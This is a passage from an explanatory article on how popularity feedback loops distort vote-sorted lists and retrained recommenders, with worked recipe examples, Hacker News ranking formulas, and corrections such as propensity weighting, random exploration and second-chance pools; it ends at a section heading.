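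For early steps such as viewing a product page, the median increase was 29 per cent in the experiments and 173 per cent by matching. For final steps such as buying, it was 5 per cent in the experiments and 64 per cent by matching. A newer statistical method came closer to the experimental results but still gave 83 per cent for early steps and 24 per cent for final steps. Facebook shows ads to people it expects to respond, and the data behind those choices were mostly missing from the records. Gordon and colleagues concluded that the errors came more from the data than from the methods.

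A ranking system that promotes posts it expects to do well creates the same problem, so the true effect of a climb on r/popular may be well below 8 per cent. But the size of the error in advertising isn't a good guide to its size here, because an auction that selects ads for each person is much more complicated than one shared list, and the people running a ranking can log everything it uses.

Better evidence comes from events that change an item's exposure for reasons unrelated to its appeal. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, found such events in nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people. They identified more than 4,000 products on Amazon that had a sudden surge of visitors while searches and direct visits to the product recommended beside them stayed level.

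Suppose the soup's page recommends a bread recipe, and on a normal day 120 of its 1,000 visitors click on it. A television programme then sends 4,000 extra visitors to the soup, and clicks on the bread rise by 120, while searches for bread do not increase. Only 3 per cent of the extra visitors clicked, compared with the usual 12 per cent. If ordinary visitors respond to the recommendation in the same way, three quarters of their clicks came from people who already wanted bread and would have found the recipe anyway. Sharma and colleagues similarly found that at least 75 per cent of clicks on Amazon's recommendations would probably have happened without them. The weak point is the assumption that ordinary visitors respond like the extra ones, since television viewers may care less about bread.

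A bug that scrambles the order of items on a page for an afternoon can provide the same kind of evidence. Some systems also make random choices routinely, such as when they break ties. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) argues that every such choice is a tiny experiment, which analysts could use if the system logged slightly more about each interaction.

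### Popularity can still track quality

A position effect does not mean that the order is badly wrong. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, asked how well popularity matched quality on Hacker News, a site for technology links, and in five sections of Reddit. He defined quality as the score an article would have received if the site had shown articles in random order without their scores. To estimate it, he recorded positions and votes every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014 and fitted this model:

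expected votes in ten minutes = exp(quality + position effect + a × age + b × log(score))

The exponential function is written exp, so each term multiplies the expected votes by a factor. a and b measure how votes change with an article's age and its displayed score. The model can separate quality from position because articles move between positions. If articles generally collect three times as many votes in third place as in twentieth, that ratio is treated as the effect of position. An article that collects more votes than others did in the same places, at the same age and score, gets a higher quality estimate.

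Stoddard tested the method on Music Lab, where its estimates could be checked. He fitted the model to the eight social worlds and used it to predict downloads in the independent one. The predictions were about 10 per cent too low but explained 80 per cent of the variation between songs.

On the news sites, the correlation between estimated quality and final score ranged from 0.54 for Reddit's world news section to 0.80 for Hacker News. Few mediocre articles became top hits, and few excellent ones finished with low scores. The correlation in Music Lab was 0.57, so only Hacker News and one section of Reddit were far above it, though Stoddard describes the relationship on the news sites as significantly stronger. The news sites' correlations may be somewhat too high, because the quality estimates and the scores come from the same votes.

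The most important limitation is that the study left out most submissions. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News during the study, but only 1,500 ever appeared in its main ranking, and the rest got too few votes to analyse. Stoddard cites Gilbert's finding that more than half of the popular images on Reddit were reposts of earlier submissions. Stoddard suggests that popularity forms in two stages: many articles disappear early regardless of quality, and among those that get a fair amount of attention, the better ones usually win. If that is right, someone who studies only the visible part of a list will overestimate how well the ranking works.

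### When old rankings grade new models

Engineers usually compare learned recommenders *offline*, by holding back some of the logged choices and checking which model predicts them best. The old system affects these tests, because people could choose only from what it had shown them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, use the term *algorithmic confounding* for the problem that arises when a platform models its users' behaviour without accounting for what it recommended to them.

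On the original recipe page, with the soup first and the stew fortieth, a thousand visitors give the soup 50 likes and the stew 20. Suppose an engineer uses these 70 likes to test two new models. One copies the old order, so its top choice, the soup, matches 50 of the likes. The other puts the stew first and matches only 20. The engineer therefore keeps the soup on top. Yet if the site had used the second model, the stew would have collected 100 likes and the soup 10, for a total of 110.

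Tests on confounded data generally favour models that resemble the system that produced the data. Public datasets have this problem too. Chaney and colleagues give the example of MovieLens, a set of film ratings that researchers often use to compare recommenders. The ratings come from a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering, so collaborative filtering will probably do well on them.

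Chaney and colleagues simulated communities of 100 users and compared recommenders that trained once with ones that retrained at every step. After a single training, similar users' choices overlapped slightly more than they would have under ideal recommendations, but the difference faded. With repeated training, the overlap kept growing without making users better off. This happened with every recommender except one that recommended at random.

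The result depends partly on which users count as similar. Chaney and colleagues paired users by the recommender's current estimate of their tastes, which changes at each retraining. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) notes that pairing users by their true, stable preferences is just as reasonable, and that the two methods lead to very different conclusions about how much recommenders make people alike. The problem with offline tests exists under either method.

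The most useful precaution is to log what the system showed and where it showed it, alongside what people chose. Engineers can use that record to give more weight to choices that the old ranking made unlikely, a correction called inverse propensity weighting.

### Restaurants that drop out of the data

A simulation with real travel records shows how much can go wrong between retrainings. In *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026) used phone location data to simulate 4,000 residents in each of the Boston, San Francisco and Detroit metropolitan areas and 8,000 in the Chicago area. The residents kept their real daily schedules. Whenever one went out to eat, a recommender suggested up to 20 places within reach that still had room, and the resident went to one of them. Over about three simulated years, the recommender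 retrained every week on the previous four months of visits.

A control version trained once, on real visits, and never again. Comparing the two gives the share of the loss that retraining caused:

share due to retraining = (unvisited with retraining − unvisited without) / unvisited with retraining

If 60 per cent of venues received no visits with retraining and 20 per cent received none without it, retraining would account for two thirds of the loss. Across the four areas and four recommenders, 21 to 71 per cent of venues received no visits with retraining, compared with 5 to 30 per cent without it. Retraining accounted for 55 to 75 per cent of the loss. In Boston, the share of unvisited venues levelled off within weeks without retraining but kept growing with it. Losses were heaviest in neighbourhoods that had few visits to begin with.

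These percentages are probably too high for a real city. In the main runs, residents followed every recommendation, and the recommender stopped suggesting any venue without a visit in the past four months, so a dropped restaurant had no obvious way to regain visitors. Real people also go into places they happen to walk past. An unvisited venue may still have had customers, because the count covered only simulated residents. The comparison between retraining and training once is more reliable than either total, since both versions share these assumptions.

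Weng and colleagues then tested a small change in Boston that raised less popular venues in every resident's list:

new score = (1 − λ) × recommender's score + λ × bonus

The bonus is 1 / log(2 + n), where n is the number of residents who visited the venue in the past four months. Both parts are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and λ sets the strength of the change. For each recommender, the researchers chose the largest tested λ that lowered offline accuracy by no more than 15 per cent. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the recommender ranks the venues people actually visited nearer the top.

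| Recommender's basis for ranking | Offline accuracy | Venues unvisited | Change in unvisited venues after re-ranking | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The resident's own most frequent venues | 0.322 | 46% | −58% | 11% |
| Venues with similar visitors | 0.308 | 21% | −54% | 14% |
| Choices of similar residents | 0.271 | 62% | −75% | 14% |
| Where people usually go next | 0.066 | 47% | −73% | 15% |

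Anyone relying on an offline test would have rejected the change every time, because the test measures the lost accuracy but not the restaurants saved. They would also have chosen the first recommender over the second, although the second was only about 4 per cent less accurate and left less than half as many venues unvisited. The test also would not have shown that, in all four areas, the first recommender left people 15 to 21 per cent more segregated by income in where they ate than they were in reality.

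The re-ranking results come from one simulation per recommender, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Weng and colleagues also tried tailoring the correction to each person by matching the share of less popular venues in their recommendations to the share in their past visits. This changed the number of unvisited venues by −9 to +1 per cent. Residents had rarely visited less popular venues, so lists that matched their histories rarely included any. This is a practical drawback of Schirmer and colleagues' proposal to use past choices as the target.

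### Warning signs and how to check them

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Early votes predict later votes | Good items start well | Compare the correlation before and after a change of ranking rule |
| Items gain activity after they climb | Outside interest caused both | Match on recent votes as well as comments, and look for climbs caused by bugs or random tie-breaking |
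| Activity drops sharply below a certain rank | Items below it are weaker | Follow the same items as they cross the line |
| Reposts succeed where the originals failed | The topic became timely | Compare the exposure of the original and the repost in their first hour |
| The model most like the old one wins offline tests | The old model was right | Repeat the test on choices people made from randomly ordered lists |
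| More items go unseen after each retraining | The catalogue grew or items went out of date | Track a fixed set of items, and simulate the system with and without retraining |

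## Correcting lists that are sorted by votes

The owner of a list with a popularity loop can change how the site scores votes, or change which items people see. Rescoring is usually less burdensome, because it takes a few lines of code and nobody has to look at bad items. But it cannot help an item that nobody has seen, since that item has no votes to rescore.

### Lowering the score of old items

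Many sites lower an item's score as it gets older. The best-known formula comes from Hacker News, where a new story starts on a page called "newest", which few people read, and moves to the front page if its score is high enough. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, recorded the top 60 stories every minute for several days and compared their order with code that the site had published. Most stories were where this formula would put them:

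score = (votes − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Age has a larger exponent than votes, so a story must collect votes faster and faster to hold its score. A story with 21 votes after two hours would need about 96 after six hours and about 1,130 after 22 hours.

About a fifth of front-page stories had a penalty, and a penalty of 0.4 had the same effect as counting each vote as 0.3 of a vote. The site automatically penalized stories from some websites, and stories with at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. To save computing, it recalculated a story's score only when someone voted for it, except that every 30 seconds it also recalculated the score of one random story from the top 50. A story that had stopped getting votes could therefore keep a high place for about 25 minutes.

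These details describe Hacker News in 2013, and the current exponents are not public. In its FAQ, Hacker News says only that it divides points by a power of the time since submission. It adds that user flags, anti-abuse software, account and site weighting, and moderators also affect rank. Social Protocols' *Towards a fairer ranking formula for Hacker News*, from about 2023, still gives the exponents as 0.8 and 1.8.

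Ageing ends a lock-in because every story eventually leaves the page. But it doesn't help recipe A, the better recipe in the earlier calculation, if the site posts both recipes at the same moment. Because they are always the same age, the formula divides their scores by the same number, and the one with more likes ranks first. If B starts five likes ahead, it will probably still hold first place until both recipes drop off the page.

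Ageing can make a slow start worse. According to Social Protocols, the story in fortieth place on the "newest" page gets an average of 0.0055 votes a minute, or one every three hours, while the top story on the front page gets 1.17 a minute. After three hours, the age term has cut a story's score to about a fifth of what the same votes would have given it at the start, even if nobody has seen the story.

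A site that lowers the rank of stories as they age also needs a rate for doing so. Miller's *Ranking News Items With Upvotes* calculates this rate from how often people visit. A story of constant appeal gains votes more slowly as it ages, because more of the visitors have already seen it. If people reload the page every four hours on average, a two-hour-old story's votes should have to grow by about 38 per cent an hour for it to keep its place. The Hacker News exponents require about 56 per cent. At six hours the figures are 7 and 28 per cent, so copying these exponents favours novelty over appeal, which may be right for news but makes little sense for recipes.

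Another option is to compare each item only with others of about the same age:

adjusted votes = (item's votes − average for its age) / standard deviation for its age

*The long-term impact of ranking algorithms in growing networks* compared rankings by raw and age-adjusted link counts in a simulated network that grew to 10,000 items, where each new item linked to six older ones. In one setting, 70 per cent of links followed the ranking and the rest followed quality, and second place drew half as many ranking-based links as first. The correlation between popularity and quality was 0.12 with raw counts and 0.35 with adjusted counts. The adjustment removes the head start that older items have. But an item that gets an early burst still scores well for its age, and its higher rank then brings it more links.

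### Dividing votes by expected views

Social Protocols proposes a more direct correction for exposure. Its example of the problem is a story submitted to Hacker News three times in two days. The first two submissions got 6 votes between them, and the third got 437.

The proposal starts from the share of the site's votes that each place usually attracts. First place on the front page gets 10.2 per cent of them, tenth place gets 2.4 per cent and fortieth gets 0.4 per cent. Every minute, the software multiplies the share for a story's current place by the number of votes cast on the whole site. If people cast nine votes in one minute and five in the next, a story in first place should have received 0.92 + 0.51 = 1.43 votes. The story's *upvote rate* is

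upvote rate = actual votes / expected votes

A story that got three votes in those two minutes would have a rate of 2.1, or about twice the average. Busy hours and good positions increase both expected and actual votes, so neither raises a story's rate. The proposed ranking keeps the ageing formula but replaces the vote count with age × upvote rate. A further adjustment counts 100 expected votes as about 71, to allow for readers who have already seen a long-running story.

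The same division ranks A above B, because in either order 30 per cent of the visitors who notice A like it, compared with 20 per cent for B. A therefore moves to the top once the site has enough likes to tell these rates apart, however large B's lead in raw counts.

This works only if the site has a roughly accurate estimate of how much attention each place gets. If it estimated that 70 per cent of visitors noticed second place, it would calculate A's rate as 19 per cent and wrongly leave B on top. Any estimate between 30 and 67.5 per cent gives the right order.

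Social Protocols uses a plain average of past votes, which can miss that range because the items in first place are usually better than the rest. On pages where A was always on top, the item in first place would have collected three times as many likes as the item in second, although first place gets only twice the attention. The expected likes would then match what A and B receive, and the site would rate the two as equal. It could avoid this by shuffling the page for a few visitors or, as Stoddard did, by following the same items as they move between places.

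Social Protocols argues that its formula would eliminate the feedback loop, but nobody has tried it on the real Hacker News front page. The group asked Hacker News to run an alternative page with the formula. The group could not simulate one itself because moderators' actions and users' flags are secret.

Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues (2020), in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking*, correct for position by modelling how people choose. They asked nearly 1,200 online workers to pick the better of two answers to questions such as how many dots a picture contained. The order of the answers was random. Workers chose the first answer 52 per cent of the time, and 59 per cent when a label described it as the most popular. This model fitted their choices:

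chance of choosing the first answer = r/2 + (1 − r) × (p + (1 − p) × s)

Here r is the share of people who choose at random, and p is the share of the others who take the first answer regardless of its content. The rest judge the answers, and s is the share of them who prefer the first. In the group that saw the label, r was 0.08 and p was 0.21.

A site that knows r and p can calculate s from the votes. With the rounded values that Burghardt and colleagues used in simulations, r = 0.09 and p = 0.2, an answer in first place should stay there only if it gets more than 59 per cent of the votes. If it gets 55 per cent, only 44 per cent of the people who judged the answers preferred it.

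Under the same model, sorting by raw votes is guaranteed to put the better answer first only if more than 1 / (2 × (1 − p)) of those who judge prefer it, which is 62.5 per cent when p is 0.2. If p is 0.5 or more, no majority is large enough to guarantee this. In the simulations, some worse answers were still on top after 20,000 votes.

The corrected ranking did at least as well as sorting by votes after 20 to 50 votes, and by 20,000 votes it was nearly always right. A wrong value for r made little difference. When both r and p were wrong, it did slightly worse but still matched or beat sorting by votes. These tests had only two answers, and most used simulated voters who behaved exactly as the model assumes. A site would also have to record which answer was on top at the time of each vote, and many do not.

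### Scoring items that have few votes

Rates are unreliable when they rest on little evidence. A story that gets one vote when the site expected 0.1 has an upvote rate of 10. Social Protocols deals with this by adding 2.3 to both the actual and the expected votes, which pulls every new story towards the average rate of 1. The story's rate then becomes 3.3 / 2.4, or about 1.4. This method is called a *Bayesian average*. For recipes it would be

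score = (likes + imaginary likes) / (viewers + imaginary viewers)

The number of imaginary likes a site adds can decide whether a good item recovers from bad luck. In the earlier trial, ten people saw each recipe, and one liked A and two liked B. If the site adds 20 imaginary viewers to each recipe, six of whom liked it, A scores 7/30 and B scores 8/30. The site features B, whose score then falls towards its true 20 per cent as more people see it. After about 40 people have seen B, its score drops below A's and the site features A instead. If only two of the imaginary viewers liked each recipe, A would score 3/30 and B 4/30. B's score would then rise towards 20 per cent, and the site would probably never feature A.

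Some designers prefer a cautious lower estimate, which subtracts a margin for chance:

score = like rate − 1.96 × √(like rate × (1 − like rate) / viewers)

With 200 likes from 1,000 viewers, B scores 17.5 per cent. A new recipe with three likes from ten viewers scores 1.6 per cent. It would need about 50 viewers at the same like rate to overtake B, and may never get them at the bottom of a long page. The lower estimate suits a shop that mainly wants to avoid recommending something bad. A site that wants to discover good recipes also needs to guarantee new ones some exposure.

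*Comment ranking algorithms* (2020) goes the other way and gives new comments a bonus that fades:

score = (up-votes − down-votes + 7 / (hours + 1)) / (7 + hours)

A comment with no votes scores 1 when it appears, 0.44 an hour later and 0.10 after five hours, so it starts near the top and sinks unless people vote for it. In simulations, this formula gave an average of 0.916 up-votes per visitor, compared with 0.899 for the Hacker News formula. Sorting by each comment's true chance of an up-vote, which no real site knows, gave 0.978, so a better formula could have added little, at least in these simulations.

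### Showing some visitors a random order

Random order shows users items that no formula would promote. How much randomness a site needs depends on how it uses the resulting likes.

Suppose the site shows A and B in random order on a share r of visits. On all other visits it sorts by the raw number of likes, and B is ahead. When the order is random, each recipe is in first place half the time, so 67.5 per cent of visitors notice it on average. The likes per visit are then

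A: 0.30 × (0.45 × (1 − r) + 0.675 × r) = 0.135 + 0.0675r

B: 0.20 × (0.90 × (1 − r) + 0.675 × r) = 0.18 − 0.045r

The two are equal when r is 0.4, so A gains on B only if more than 40 per cent of visits show the list in random order. Even then, A catches up slowly. At 41 per cent, it would need about 89,000 visits to make up a deficit of 100 likes, and at 50 per cent about 8,900.

The site can manage with far less if it uses the random visits only to estimate approval, and sorts by that estimate instead of the total. On a random visit, A gets a like with probability 0.2025 and B with probability 0.135, a difference of 0.0675. After n random visits, the standard error of the measured difference, which is the typical size of its chance error, is about

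√((0.2025 × 0.7975 + 0.135 × 0.865) / n) = √(0.278 / n)

The difference equals three standard errors when

n = 9 × 0.278 / 0.0675² ≈ 550

If 5 per cent of visits have a random order, it takes 11,000 visits to collect 550 with a random order. With a sample of that size, B would come out ahead by chance in only about one test in 700. The size of B's lead in raw likes does not affect these odds.

Once A is on top, continuing to shuffle the list for 5 per cent of visits reduces the site's likes by about 0.3 per cent, while leaving B on top would reduce them by 12.5 per cent. Identifying the better item takes longer when the two are more evenly liked. If 27 per cent of people liked B instead of 20 per cent, the site would need about 6,800 shuffled visits, or 136,000 visits in all, though leaving B on top would also lose fewer likes.

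The calculation is less encouraging for a site with thousands of submissions, most of them poor. Luu proposed in *Randomize HN* (2013) adding a little random noise to each story's rank on Hacker News. A story one vote short of the front page might have a 60 per cent chance of getting that vote and then a hundred more, and a 40 per cent chance of finishing with two. Noise would give such stories some time on the front page even if they didn't get that vote.

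Hacker News tried it, but Luu later added that the experiment had not worked very well, because a lot of junk briefly reached the front page. The site's moderator, Daniel Gackle, who posts as dang, called the experiment "a disaster" in *Show HN: Second-Chance Pool* (2021). The typical new submission was poor, and readers wanted to know how it had got onto the front page. Luu thought better settings might reduce the junk, but concluded that no amount of tuning would match selection by people.

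The 2018 network study also tested giving five of the top ten places to randomly chosen items. This random promotion spread popularity more evenly. It made little difference to how well popularity matched quality when attention was spread widely. But it weakened the match when most attention went to the top few places and at least 70 per cent of links followed the ranking.

Those links did not depend on quality, so a bad item in a promoted place gained as many as a good one would have. On the recipe page, visitors still judge what they see, so a promoted dish that nobody likes gains no votes. The study's warning therefore applies most directly to counts that rise on exposure alone, such as automatic plays. On a site where people vote after reading, the main problem is that promotion tries readers' patience, as Hacker News found.

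### Second chances chosen by people

Hacker News replaced random promotion with a *second-chance pool*, which it started in late 2014. There are too many old submissions for people to read, so software first searches them for likely candidates. Moderators and a small group of reviewers then choose the ones they find interesting. Every so often, software places a random story from the pool near the bottom of the front page.

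In an earlier comment, dang explained that the software does this by reducing the story's age penalty or adding a few points. The story gets a few minutes of exposure, then rises or disappears depending on ordinary votes. If a story is too old for a small boost to work, the moderators sometimes invite the person who posted it to resubmit it.

This addresses the weakness of ageing, because a story that nobody saw gets back the time it lost. It also keeps most of the junk away from readers. When someone asked in 2021 how much of the front page came from the pool and the invitations, dang counted nine stories out of thirty. One project, Yayagram, was submitted nearly a dozen times and went almost unnoticed, then reached first place after an invitation. Hacker News still lists both the pool and the invited stories.

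The evidence for human selection is thin because it comes from the people who run the system and from users who like it. Success on the front page shows that readers welcomed the chosen stories, but not that the reviewers found the best of the overlooked stories. A moderator could learn more by promoting a random half of the chosen stories and a few that the reviewers rejected, then comparing their votes per expected view.

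Human selection also introduces the reviewers' own tastes and habits. The software that finds candidates takes a user's past submissions into account, and dang acknowledged that this could favour people who had already done well. The moderators try to offset this by looking for the earliest submission of the same story and promoting that one. Second chances also do nothing to demote a mediocre story that an early burst has already put on the front page.

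### False votes

A ranking is easiest to manipulate through an item's first few votes, because they can move it from a page that few people read to one that many people read. In spring 2014, the writer Gwern tested this on Hacker News by taking the five newest stories at a time and deciding at random whether to vote for each. *Describing HN submissions; estimating manipulability* analyses about 300 of these stories and reports that 27 per cent of those given the extra vote scored more than 10 points, a rough sign that they had reached the front page, compared with 15 per cent of those without it.

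One vote therefore roughly doubled the odds, though the plausible range runs from a 16 per cent increase to nearly a fourfold one. Gwern chose the newest stories to maximise the effect, and a vote for a story about to drop off the "newest" page would have had less effect.

Luu wrote that in 2013 a story often needed only two or three votes to reach the front page, but that by 2019 the number seemed much higher, even at quiet times. *Beyond the Front Page* (2025) puts the minimum at four votes from other users, though a story with four must still outrank others to get a place. Raykar, in *How the Lobsters front page works*, examined the open code of Lobsters, a smaller site for links about computing, and found that early votes also count for more there. Leaving comments aside, going from 9 votes to 99 offsets 22 hours of age, and so does going from 99 to 999.

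Lists sorted by average rating have the same weak point. Fujisaki and Yang (2026), in *Hijacking online reviews*, simulated 50 items with one dishonest reviewer, who gave the worst item the highest rating and the best item the lowest. Later users were honest, but most preferred to review items that already had high averages. The two false ratings did the most damage when the items had no earlier reviews, much less when each item had two honest reviews, and almost none when each had five or ten.

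Falsely rating many items did less harm than falsely rating just two, because it partly evened out the differences that attract later reviewers. A few users who sought out low-rated items also helped. Most of the benefit appeared once they made up 10 per cent of users, and came mainly from stopping the worst item's rise. They were less effective at bringing the best item back.

Fujisaki and Yang suggest keeping popularity out of the ranking, or giving it less weight, until an item has enough honest reviews. Burghardt and colleagues suggest ordering items at random, or hiding their popularity, until they have enough votes. But a real site can't tell which of the first five reviews are honest, and an attacker with five accounts could supply them all. The simulation had only one attacker, so it did not test this.

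The remedies change what an attacker can gain:

| Remedy | What becomes harder | What becomes easier |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing | Keeping a false lead for long | Beating older items with a few fast votes |
| Votes per expected view | Profiting from a false start after honest readers arrive | Inflating the rate of an item few people have seen |
| Imaginary votes or viewers | Moving a new item with one or two votes | Little |
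| Sorting by likes from random visits | Getting false votes counted | Little, if accounts cannot choose their group |
| Random promotion | Buying a place with votes | Winning a place by submitting many items |
| Second chances | Buying a place with votes | Lobbying the reviewers |

False votes need the most care when stories are ranked by votes per expected view. Suppose a story has an expected total of 0.2 votes and no real ones, and its owner adds five false votes. Even with Social Protocols' 2.3 imaginary votes, its rate jumps to 2.9 and it will probably reach the front page. If its true rate is half the average, it will collect about ten real votes there by the time the expected total reaches 20. Its estimated rate then falls to about 0.8, and it drops in the ranking. If stories were ranked by raw vote counts, the five false votes would keep their full value and lead to more votes. Social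 Protocols also suggests counting only votes from a story's most recent expected views, so that an attacker would have to keep adding false ones.

The random visits used to estimate approval are harder to exploit. After 550 of them, A has about 37 more likes than B. If the site assigns only 5 per cent of accounts to the random group, B's supporters would need about 740 accounts to cancel that difference. On the page sorted by raw counts, five early likes gave B an 81 per cent chance of winning for good. The protection disappears if accounts can get another chance to join the random group by reloading the page.

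Second chances are safe from false votes only while a trusted group chooses the stories. Hacker News has long planned to let all its users nominate stories, but according to dang, people overwhelm any such mechanism with their own material as soon as it opens, and they want to do this more as the site gets better.

No formula removes the need to detect false accounts. In July 2026, Social Media Today's *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* reported that Reddit had been removing almost two million false votes on posts every day for three months. Digg, a relaunched link-sharing site, cut most of its staff in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026). Its chief executive blamed both its failure to win users from established platforms and automated accounts that had undermined its voting.

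Software that detects vote manipulation can penalize articles by mistake. When Shirriff's article about the Hacker News formula reached the front page, a penalty of 0.2 removed it within minutes, and it never returned. He calculated that it would otherwise have been in fifth place. He later heard that the software for catching colluding voters had been triggered in error.

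## Correcting recommenders that retrain on their own results

A recommender that retrains is harder to correct than a vote formula, which stays corrected until someone edits it. Users react to the recommender's corrected ranking, and the next version of the model learns from their reactions. This retraining can spread the correction to similar items or cancel it within days.

Engineers can intervene at four points:

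| Where | What changes | Example on the recipe site |
|---|---|---|
| Served scores | The final ranking, after the model has made its predictions | Multiply the score of every recipe less than a week old by 1.2 |
| Training data | How much each logged click counts | Count a click in a poor position more than a click at the top |
| Model structure | Which influences the model has to learn separately | Add a part that learns only the effect of position |
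| Exploration rule | Which uncertain items visitors see | Show recipes whose click rate the model cannot yet predict well |

Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) make this division in *Breaking the Loop*. They ran live tests at all four points on the YouTube Music homepage.

### Weighting clicks by the chance of being noticed

Suppose the site with recipes A and B now trains a model on clicks, with B in the top slot. As before, 90 per cent of visitors notice the top slot and 45 per cent notice the second. Recipe A appeals to 30 per cent of those who notice it, and B to 20 per cent. In 1,000 showings, B gets 180 clicks and A gets 135, so a model trained on the raw counts learns that people prefer B.

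*Inverse propensity weighting* divides each recipe's clicks by the probability, or propensity, that a visitor noticed it:

B: 180 / 0.90 = 200

A: 135 / 0.45 = 300

These are the clicks each recipe would have received if all 1,000 visitors had noticed it. The arithmetic is the same as dividing votes by expected views, but here the software applies it during training. It counts each click on B as 1.11 clicks and each click on A as 2.22, and the extra weight on A's clicks also raises the model's predictions for similar recipes.

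As with expected views, estimating the second slot's attention at 70 per cent would wrongly leave B on top, since A would get credit for only 135 / 0.70 = 193 clicks. Retraining won't expose the mistake, because the unchanged order keeps producing about 180 clicks for B and 135 for A.

Small probabilities make the estimate noisy. Suppose A is so low on the page that only 1 per cent of visitors notice it. In 1,000 showings it gets three clicks on average, and each one counts as 100. The estimate is still 300 on average, but its typical chance error is about 170, compared with 24 when A is in second place. Engineers often cap the weights to reduce this noise, but that brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 1.4, A's 135 clicks from second place count as 189 instead of 300, and B stays on top.

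Ranganathan and colleagues never ran this method live, because training was unstable even with capped weights. They used the model's own logged click predictions as the propensities. A song can have a low predicted click rate because few people notice it or because few people want it, so these weights may also have given too much weight to clicks on unappealing songs. Their difficulties are therefore weak evidence against weighting by a measured position effect.

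### A separate part of the model for position

A *position-bias tower* is a small sub-model that learns the effect of position while the main model learns how appealing each item is. Engineers train the two together to predict clicks, then drop the tower and rank items by the main model alone. In the usual version, the two parts add up:

log-odds of a click = appeal of the item + effect of its position

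The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). B's click rate of 18 per cent at the top gives −1.52, and A's rate of 13.5 per cent in second place gives −1.86. The model has to explain a difference of 0.34, and if B is always on top, it can do so in many ways:

| Advantage the tower assigns to the top slot | Difference in appeal left for the main model | Order after dropping the tower |
|---|---|---|
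| 0 | B ahead by 0.34 | B first |
| 0.34 | None | Tie |
| 0.83 | A ahead by 0.49 | A first |

All three explanations fit the logs perfectly, and more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them, but swapping the recipes for some visitors would. After the swap, A's click rate at the top would be 27 per cent, which implies an advantage of 0.86 for the top slot. B's click rate in second place would be 9 per cent, which implies an advantage of 0.80. Only the last row of the table is close to both estimates.

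Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when such a model can separate position from appeal. It can do so if swaps link all the positions in a chain, as when one recipe has been in first and second place and another in second and third. Not every item has to appear in every position. Similar items can also link positions. If two nearly identical soups appear in different positions, the difference in their clicks shows the effect of position. However, the more details the model uses to describe each recipe, the fewer near-identical pairs it will find. Extra inputs to the tower also make the task harder because every combination of inputs needs links. Five positions, three content types and two device types give 30 combinations.

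Even with enough links, a tower can absorb real relevance. A good ranking puts appealing items at the top, so position predicts clicks partly because people notice the top items more and partly because they like those items more. If the tower learns both effects, dropping it discards information about what people like. *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models* (2024) describes a proposed remedy that randomly switches off parts of the tower during training, so that the model can't use position as a shortcut. It also notes that an earlier model with a tower ranked items only marginally better than one without correction.

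In simulations, Hager and colleagues found that the old ranking caused problems when the new model made systematic errors that correlated with placement. Even a good old ranking did no harm when the model could describe users' behaviour correctly and had enough links. Suppose the recipe site used to favour dishes from an editor's list of tested recipes, and the new model doesn't have that list. Tested recipes get more clicks and appear near the top, so the tower attributes their extra clicks to position. The researchers created a similar gap by giving the old ranking 136 facts about each search result and the new model only 100. The less random the old ranking was, the more it distorted the estimated position effect. An old ranking that put the worst results first caused just as much distortion.

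They reduced the problem by weighting each example by the inverse of how often the old system had put that item in that position. Unlike weighting by attention, this makes the data look as if every item had spent equal time in every position. It removed the extra distortion whenever the old ranking included some randomness, though the model's own errors remained. It had no effect when the order was completely fixed, because weighting can't supply data for placements that never occurred.

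### Showing items the model is unsure about

*Uncertainty-driven exploration* collects the missing evidence by giving some preference to items whose predicted click rates have wide margins of error. An *upper confidence bound* rule adds part of the margin to the prediction. *Thompson sampling* draws a random value from each item's range of plausible click rates and ranks the items by those values.

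Suppose the model predicts a click rate of 18 per cent for a familiar recipe, with a typical error of 1 percentage point, and 15 per cent for a new one, with a typical error of 6 points. Under Thompson sampling, the new recipe ranks higher about 31 per cent of the time. If 1,000 people see it and 15 per cent click, its typical error falls to about 1 point and it ranks higher only about 2 per cent of the time, so the extra exposure mostly ends once the estimate is precise enough. Random promotion, which filled the Hacker News front page with junk, ignores how good an item is likely to be.

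A neural network doesn't automatically produce a reliable margin of error. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, added one to the ranking model of a Google short-video service with billions of users. Their network summarises each pairing of a user and a video in 128 numbers just before it makes its final prediction. The software keeps a running record of the summaries in the training data and assigns a wide margin to any pairing whose summary is unlike them. The margins tended to be wider for newer and less popular videos and had almost no relation to how active the user was. A check that needed more computation, comparing the predictions of five versions of the model, gave a similar pattern.

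A new service can also plan its exploration in advance. Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025), in *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, propose showing each new user two creators in a set order, with every ordered pair shown to the same number of users. With two creators, half of the users see A first and half see B first. If A is better, and users follow the first creator they see and then the second only if it is better, A ends up with twice as many followers as B. In simulations, each creator ranked at least as high in popularity as in quality in at least 80 per cent of runs. Without the paired start, the worst-affected creator did so in 57 per cent of runs when recommendations followed popularity and 58 per cent when they were random.

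This design needs a lot of users. If users judge correctly 80 per cent of the time, a 95 per cent chance of getting any one comparison right requires 78 users per pair, according to the formula that Jaoua and colleagues derived. A hundred creators form 9,900 ordered pairs, so the total is about 770,000 users. The method also assumes that everyone agrees on who is better, and its benefit shrank when the simulated service already had a strong popularity bias.

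### The YouTube Music trial

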